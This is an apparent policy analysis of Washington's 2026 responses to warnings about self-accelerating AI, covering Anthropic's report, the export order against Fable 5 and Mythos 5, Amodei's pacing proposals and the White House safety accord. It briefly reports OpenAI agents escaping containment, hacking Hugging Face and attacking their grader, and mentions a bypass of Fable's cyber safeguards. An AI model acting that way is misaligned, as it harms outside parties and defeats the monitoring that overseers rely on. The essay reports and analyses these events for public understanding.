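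On June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. The company released the model generally on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, therefore calls the program "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the framework as a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules.

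The critics are probably right that companies can't comfortably refuse an official request when the same government has just shut down a competitor's product. But GPT-5.6 reached the public only 13 days late, and Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. A delayed release also doesn't stop a company from training its next model. Of the four responses to a warning, the order counts as carrying on. The measures against Anthropic and OpenAI briefly restricted particular models, but neither they nor the order slowed AI development generally.

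The episode suggests that official statements are a poor basis for forecasting policy. Between April and June, the administration considered licensing, disowned the idea, canceled a voluntary review, adopted a shorter one and then took a model off the market. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) called this "vibe policymaking". Officials' concerns moved from one model to another during those three months, and different people had spoken to the president most recently, but Trump's goal of staying ahead of China didn't change.

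### Would the review detect AI that speeds up AI research?

The order does not mention using AI to automate AI research. The classified tests it sets up are for cyber capabilities, so officials could complete them without learning whether a model can design experiments or improve how a company trains its next model.

Officials might still end up reviewing the models that could accelerate AI research. Coding skill helps with both hacking and AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview, which caused the alarm, also did very well in Anthropic's test with training code. A model that could do much of an AI researcher's job would probably be good enough at hacking to count as covered. The NSA would then have it for up to 30 days and could run other tests if someone thought to ask for them. The framework's vague reference to "national security risks" would allow these tests if officials decided that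 self-accelerating AI is such a risk.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and officials at the August briefing encouraged companies to submit models close to release, not early versions. Like CAISI's tests, the review could therefore come too late to catch the start of an acceleration. If a company kept its best research model to itself, there would be no release and so no review.

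A single review would also be insufficient, because developers continue to change models after the main training run. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold, classified or not, needs to be paired with a way to detect important changes like these.

The order lets a worried company approach the government about a model still under development, and the agencies involved include the NSA, which is better placed than CAISI to handle secrets. But the order doesn't require the company to report how much of its research AI is doing, or specify what officials should do if they find out.

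## Washington's response to Anthropic's June 2026 warning of recursive self-improvement

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on frontier models, Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", which warned that AI was already speeding up its own development and might one day do all of it without people. This was the clearest warning of self-accelerating AI that Washington had received until the industry's appeals that September, but federal officials barely reacted in public. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, but it did so for a different reason.

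### Clark's forecast in May

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who wrote the report with his colleague Marina Favaro, had made a more specific prediction a month earlier. In the May 4 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but he thought a model well below the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

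Clark relied on public evidence, including PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents train small open-weight models to do better on a set of benchmarks. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April, while versions trained by human experts scored 51%. Clark conceded that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he argued that most AI research is patient engineering and doesn't need them.

He also explained why full automation could be dangerous even if safety methods were very good. Suppose a method for keeping models aligned is 99.9% accurate, each model applies it to the next, and the errors compound. After *n* generations the accuracy is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Real errors might not build up this neatly, but people who no longer took part in each step would have less chance to catch them.

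### The evidence in "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic began with the length of tasks that AI can finish. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks of about four minutes. A year later the best Claude model managed an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. The length was doubling about every four months, and Anthropic calculated that if the trend held, AI might do tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026 and weeks in 2027.

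According to Anthropic's internal figures, Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

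Faster coding also speeds up research only as far as coding is what takes the time. If coding takes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic mentioned without working through an example. If coding was half the work and became eight times as fast, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. If it was 80% of the work, research would go 3.3 times as fast. Anthropic had already found that its staff couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

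Recursive self-improvement would also require AI to choose good research directions, and the evidence that it could was thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April. But in 127 other cases, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

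In a separate experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

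Overall, this is good evidence of partial acceleration but weak evidence about when AI might work without people. Much of it came from company records that outsiders could not check, though the government could have asked to see them.

### When Anthropic would slow down

Anthropic gave no date for recursive self-improvement, writing only that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thought unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the research while people set its direction, and Anthropic thought the industry was probably heading there. In the third, AI builds its own successors. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the breakthrough was "perhaps two years away", which is closer to Clark's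 forecast than to anything in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's position on a slowdown was also milder than the headlines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause. What Anthropic actually wanted was for the world "to have the option" of one. It expected to slow down or pause itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause, it said, would need:

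- several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions;
- a way for each to verify that the others had stopped;
- rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic admitted that a coordinated pause would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly kept going could take the lead. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which developer was ahead.

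Goldstein pointed out that the report never mentions China, which he considered the biggest obstacle to a pause. Vance had named the same obstacle in Rome a year earlier. Anthropic's conditions largely address this concern, since nobody has to pause until everyone does. The administration could therefore have paid for research on verification, or raised the subject with Beijing, without giving up any of its lead.

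The report did not ask Trump or Congress for anything specific. Anthropic planned to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement in the coming months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Dario Amodei was more direct in a June 10 essay, which called for mandatory testing by outside experts in four areas, including automated research that could accelerate the other dangers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Congress could have required this testing without any foreign government's help.

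### Officials and members of Congress

No public record shows that any federal agency studied Anthropic's findings or asked for the data behind them, or that Congress held a hearing on the report. Trump signed his national security directive the day after the report came out, but the timing does not show that the report led to the directive. CAISI or the NSA may have asked Anthropic questions privately, since both already worked with the company. In May, the company's research institute had proposed a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a sudden and very rapid improvement in AI, to test how company leaders and governments would make decisions (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). The administration did not announce taking part in any such drill.

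A few members of Congress showed interest in self-improving AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that before Anthropic's report, Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about the strategic surprise that automated AI research might bring, at a House hearing on why American AI must lead. In a later letter, Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind one of the chip bills, urged federal agencies to evaluate AI that could improve itself without human oversight. LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems* reports that he supported Trump's June 2 order and wanted the tests to be voluntary. No other Republican lawmaker is known to have come as close to asking for what the order left out, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's report prompted the letter.

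In August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about its security incidents and asked whether it would continue to pursue AI that "could recursively self-improve itself" before it had safeguards against a repeat (Representative Casar's office). Anthropic replied on August 24, and the Democrats raised the question again in a follow-up letter. They were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer, and they asked about Anthropic's plans rather than the government's.

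### Sacks and the critics outside government

The best-known reply came from David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March and now co-chaired the president's science council. He was still influential, having helped stop Trump's order in May, but he was speaking for himself.

Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons and warned that recursive self-improvement could end humanity, only to "race ahead anyway". He added, "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you" (Outlook Business). *What's Happening Now* has a longer version of the post, which begins as a joke about how to get an AI company nationalized.

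He attacked Anthropic's conduct without addressing its evidence, and his complaint would apply however near or distant the danger was. Ten months earlier, he had dismissed predictions of runaway AI partly because people still had to set goals and check the work. Anthropic's data are directly relevant to that argument, and some of them support it, since people were still choosing the research problems.

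But the charge of inconsistency is fair. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Nolan also noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public a week before the report. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposed pause a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option that Anthropic did not plan to use.

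Marcus was right that Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the promise, because the conditions were far from being met. The company gave up more in late November, when it delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In June, though, an official who distrusted Anthropic could find plenty of reasons to ignore the warning without examining it.

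### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse and gave a smaller group access to Mythos with some of those safeguards removed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anyone who got around Fable's safeguards could therefore use some of the capabilities Anthropic reserved for approved users.

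Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), he relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

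Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who worked at Anthropic.

The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, knew of no earlier case of the government using export controls on a particular frontier model. The choice of regulation was odd, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the order, because the regulation is meant for a defined set of military-intelligence users. Lutnick had applied its license requirement to every foreigner.

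On June 18, House members from both parties asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn. He didn't say what made these two models unusually dangerous. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's cyber safeguards.

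Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it disputed the danger. It had watched a demonstration of the bypass, which turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account.

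The shutdown hurt more people than the order named. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses that had built Fable into their software lost access overnight. Allied governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". The order gave foreign buyers a good reason to avoid building on American AI, although the action plan had aimed to get the world to do so.

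### How the order ended

Trump's comments about Anthropic soon became friendlier than his administration's actions toward it. In an interview that Axios posted on June 19, he said he did not view the company as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" after the order (Bloomberg's *Trump says he doesn't see Anthropic as US security threat* (2026)). His administration's lawyers were still defending the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

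On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to measures that would make Fable's cyber abilities harder to abuse (Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), evidently using the word differently from AI researchers.

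### Hostility to Anthropic, or a security measure?

Less than four months before the order, Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and many observers suspected a grudge against the company. Just Security described a widespread suspicion that senior officials were choosing favorites for personal and political reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match what the bypass had shown, but Lutnick put no controls on GPT-5.5. Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, found it "baffling" that the administration would relax chip controls for China while cutting off America's allies from a model.

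However, the complaint that led to the order seems to have come from one of Anthropic's business partners. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon had little reason to invent them, since it was a major investor in Anthropic. It took the concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom a source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

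The order was brief, which also fits a security explanation. Lutnick lifted the controls once Anthropic had strengthened its protections, while officials who only wanted to punish the company could have kept Fable off the market for months. In late June, the government also got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though by request rather than by legal order.

The restriction on foreigners still makes little sense as a response to the bypass, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign spy. The most likely explanation is that Lutnick used export law, which is about foreigners, because it was the quickest tool he had. The order was probably a real security measure that was poorly suited to its purpose. Earlier hostility may have made officials quicker to use force against Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that it was the main motive. In August, a group of senators accepted that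 the administration might have had real concerns, but warned that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" when the process is opaque (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

### Two warnings, eight days apart

In June's second case, officials had a demonstration, a complaint from a large company, a specific product and existing legal powers to issue an order with immediate effect. They could also act without slowing any other American developer. Anthropic's June 4 warning came with no deadline and no dangerous product to withdraw, and the remedy it described needed rival companies and foreign governments to cooperate. Officials who cared equally about both dangers might still have dealt with the bypass first. But that took 18 days, and they did no visible work on the danger Anthropic had described in the months that followed.

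AI companies may also have learned from the order to be careful about what they disclose. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the shutdown and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." If other executives agreed with him, they would have a reason to withhold alarming findings, and the government depends on them to report self-accelerating AI.

Lutnick's order also did not restrict the activity Anthropic had warned about. The company's American researchers could legally keep using both models to build the next one. The order barred its foreign researchers from doing so, which may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, but only as a side effect. To slow self-acceleration, Lutnick would have needed to limit how Anthropic used its models in its own laboratory, and he could have done that without restricting its customers.

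## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. In a June report, Anthropic had asked only for the option of a pause. On September 13, Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown. On September 29 he and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord that sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

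### The July hacking incident

Part of the alarm came from an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. One of its AI agents had escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code for AI models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) cites a White House official who said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that took a risky action its developer had not intended.

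In June the Commerce Department had taken two Anthropic models off the market because their safeguards could be bypassed. This time AI had actually broken into another company, and the White House reportedly only monitored the situation. One difference is that OpenAI's agents were internal, so officials had no product to withdraw.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did not propose to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps:

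1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
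3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

The evaluators make the other two steps more credible, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can see what it is doing. The second step needs the federal government's help. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver that would let them coordinate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

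Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. By 2026 models did both, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

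The executives gave up little by agreeing on social media, but Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The delay limited OpenAI's options but may not have deprived it of much money, since by late September the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### How much of the essay was about self-accelerating AI?

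News coverage focused on swarms, large groups of AI agents that work together. They appear in the headline of Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, and in the summary line of Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. Amodei, however, listed self-accelerating AI first, writing that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

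Amodei's second concern was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that in six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

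The date that reporters quoted is therefore when Amodei expected a dangerous swarm. He did not say when AI might build its successors without people. But the two concerns are connected. AI was improving quickly because it was helping to build its successors, and that pace was why he expected the swarm so soon.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Better containment, monitoring and network security would reduce the danger from a swarm without slowing research, but slowing self-acceleration means limiting how companies use their own models in research. An official who knew the essay only from headlines could reasonably have thought that better security would address its warning.

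### Trump's replies

Trump had dismissed fears of extinction on September 10, two days before the essay came out. On September 13, reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he named neither the forces nor any particular rule.

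The next day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang also considered the risks overblown. "It's a hoax," Trump told him, adding that robots would not take over the world. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

In July 2025 Trump had granted that AI was perilous and argued that this was a reason to develop it first. He was now also denying the danger, although the evidence for it had grown. Proof that the danger is real would rebut his claim of a "hoax", but he could still argue that China must not win. His reply about robots also did not address Amodei's claims, which were about hijacked computers and AI speeding up AI research.

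Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, since people rarely ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are frightened. The companies could still be wrong about the danger. Trump's objection is also hard to reconcile with his allies' suspicion that the rules were a scheme to enrich the companies. Vance suspected a Trojan horse, and David Sacks saw "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to hold back newer rivals.

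### Could the companies slow down without Washington?

Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's science council, answered Amodei and Altman on September 13 in a post quoted in NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote. He said he supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

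Sacks was right that a company acting alone needs no permission. But he also told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement among competitors. Trump could have removed that obstacle, or at least tried to, without imposing any rules.

Lawsuits are also a weaker restraint on the worst disasters than on ordinary ones, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. Another problem is that Sacks, by his own account in his remark about the lab, could not see the danger he was advising the president on.

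Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed one big meeting of industry leaders. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that Congress would lose the race if it rushed to regulate in an emergency session. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted decisive action to slow development, but neither man offered a concrete plan.

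Johnson had a point about China. CAISI had put the American lead at roughly four to eight months, so if Chinese developers kept their pace, the extra year Amodei hoped for would erase that lead. The lead may have grown since then if self-acceleration was mainly helping American companies, but Amodei's claim that a slowdown need not sacrifice it depends heavily on China slowing too, or on export controls holding China back.

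Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the same arithmetic but treats China as a reason to seek a joint slowdown, whereas Johnson treated it as a reason not to start one. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research now, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

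### Trump's meeting with Xi

Trump had an early chance to raise a joint slowdown when President Xi Jinping came to Washington for a three-day summit that ended on September 25, less than two weeks after the essay. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also launched a dialogue on AI, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports, but left their technology competition unresolved.

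The announced results included no limit on AI development. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, writes that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump planned to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, saw more personal diplomacy than breakthroughs.

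Some analysts nevertheless thought the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the summit's trade deals, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The channel could help if, for example, a swarm escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals. Leaders in Beijing might take the attack for an act of war, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But such a call comes after something has gone wrong, and the channel gives neither country a way to check how fast the other is developing AI.

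The dialogue could become a place to negotiate those checks. It also shows that the administration was willing to talk with China about the dangers even though it rejected global governance. Kratsios had objected to giving international bodies authority, and a bilateral channel doesn't do that.

### The accord of September 29

Four days after the summit and five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which had one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Nadella, who had sympathized with a slowdown, did not sign.

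The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits. They set no dates at the signing, but on December 3 they agreed to the deadlines in the last column.

| Layer | What it is meant to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
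| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

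Suppose a model in training starts probing a computer network it has no reason to access. The controls should detect this, and the internal team should make sure engineers find the cause. The auditor checks whether the controls worked and the team did its job. If a manager ignores the problem to meet a launch date, the team and the auditor can take it to directors who don't work for that manager.

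That last step addresses a weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned of the danger months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, but executives dismissed the warnings. A board committee might have helped, if its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

The accord goes further than Trump's June order in one respect. The government's review of frontier models starts shortly before release, but the companies have now promised to monitor models during training, when self-acceleration would be easier to catch. But they listed only hacking, biological and chemical threats as risks to watch for, not automated AI research. The reports go to each company's own directors, so a board could learn that AI was doing most of the company's research without anyone in government finding out.

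The accord contains a weaker version of the first step in Amodei's plan, since it does not require auditors to have the same access as employees. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, which covers part of the second step. The accord omits the plan's limit on the rate of progress. Huang had rejected the case for a slowdown two weeks earlier and was very unlikely to sign a promise to slow down, so the six could agree only on measures that did not restrict the pace.

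The accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories wrote that they would follow the measures even without a legal requirement, and that it might eventually make sense to put them into laws or regulations. They gave no date or triggering event for doing so.

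The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly at the same event. He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken earlier that month, 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

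### "Super Intelligence"

The accord's title uses the term "super intelligence". The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, and leaves existing laws unchanged. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition and asked Congress to write the new term into law, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The White House said that Trump and Xi had also agreed on the term.

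Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical kind of AI, but federal documents now use the term for all AI, including programs that sort mail. An official who follows the order could misunderstand an expert's warning that superintelligence may arrive next year, because the official has worked with what the order calls "super intelligence" for years. Lawmakers who want to restrict the hypothetical kind will have to define it carefully.

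The order is weak evidence of whether Trump would slow AI down, because changing a name takes little effort. But it does show how he wanted people to think about powerful AI, less than three weeks after industry leaders had asked the public to worry about it. Giella reports that some agencies were still saying "AI" in December. Trump himself expressed a small reservation on December 4. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

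### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had tried to justify the ban on Anthropic; Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

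*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI progress. The deadline falls in mid-February 2027, a month before the earliest date Amodei gave for the dangerous swarm he feared. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

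The third area came closer than any earlier official assignment to the loss of control that Amodei described, and it is broad enough to include self-accelerating AI. But the task force gave the report to Sacks's science council, whose first members were mostly technology executives. They understand AI development better than most officials, though several of their companies would lose money from a slowdown.

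On December 3 the task force met the six companies to set the accord's deadlines, which the White House published that evening. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part for Musk. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to put minimum standards in place, so the auditors will at first have no agreed minimum to audit against. Those standards are internal to the companies, which also choose their auditors. The board committees have the softest deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have the committees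 meet by January 31.

### What Amodei asked for next

Amodei called the accord "a start" when he signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, Amodei (2026) credited the accord with promoting steps similar to his own across the industry and praised the incident hotline with China. He asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace AI development. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

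The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability.

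On that assumption, waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted in September. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Häggström is therefore right that Anthropic's own limit would cause little delay, but the legal limit Amodei proposed is much more serious.

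Concern about self-acceleration had also spread to Meta, which had opposed government review in May. Alexandr Wang, now its chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

### Self-policing, or a first step?

Of the four responses to a warning, Washington chose to carry on. Trump rejected a general slowdown, and the accord does not restrict any model or company. A company might hold back a model because an auditor found a problem, but that would be the company's own decision. Trump also kept pushing for more data centers, which would speed up AI, but he had wanted those before the warning.

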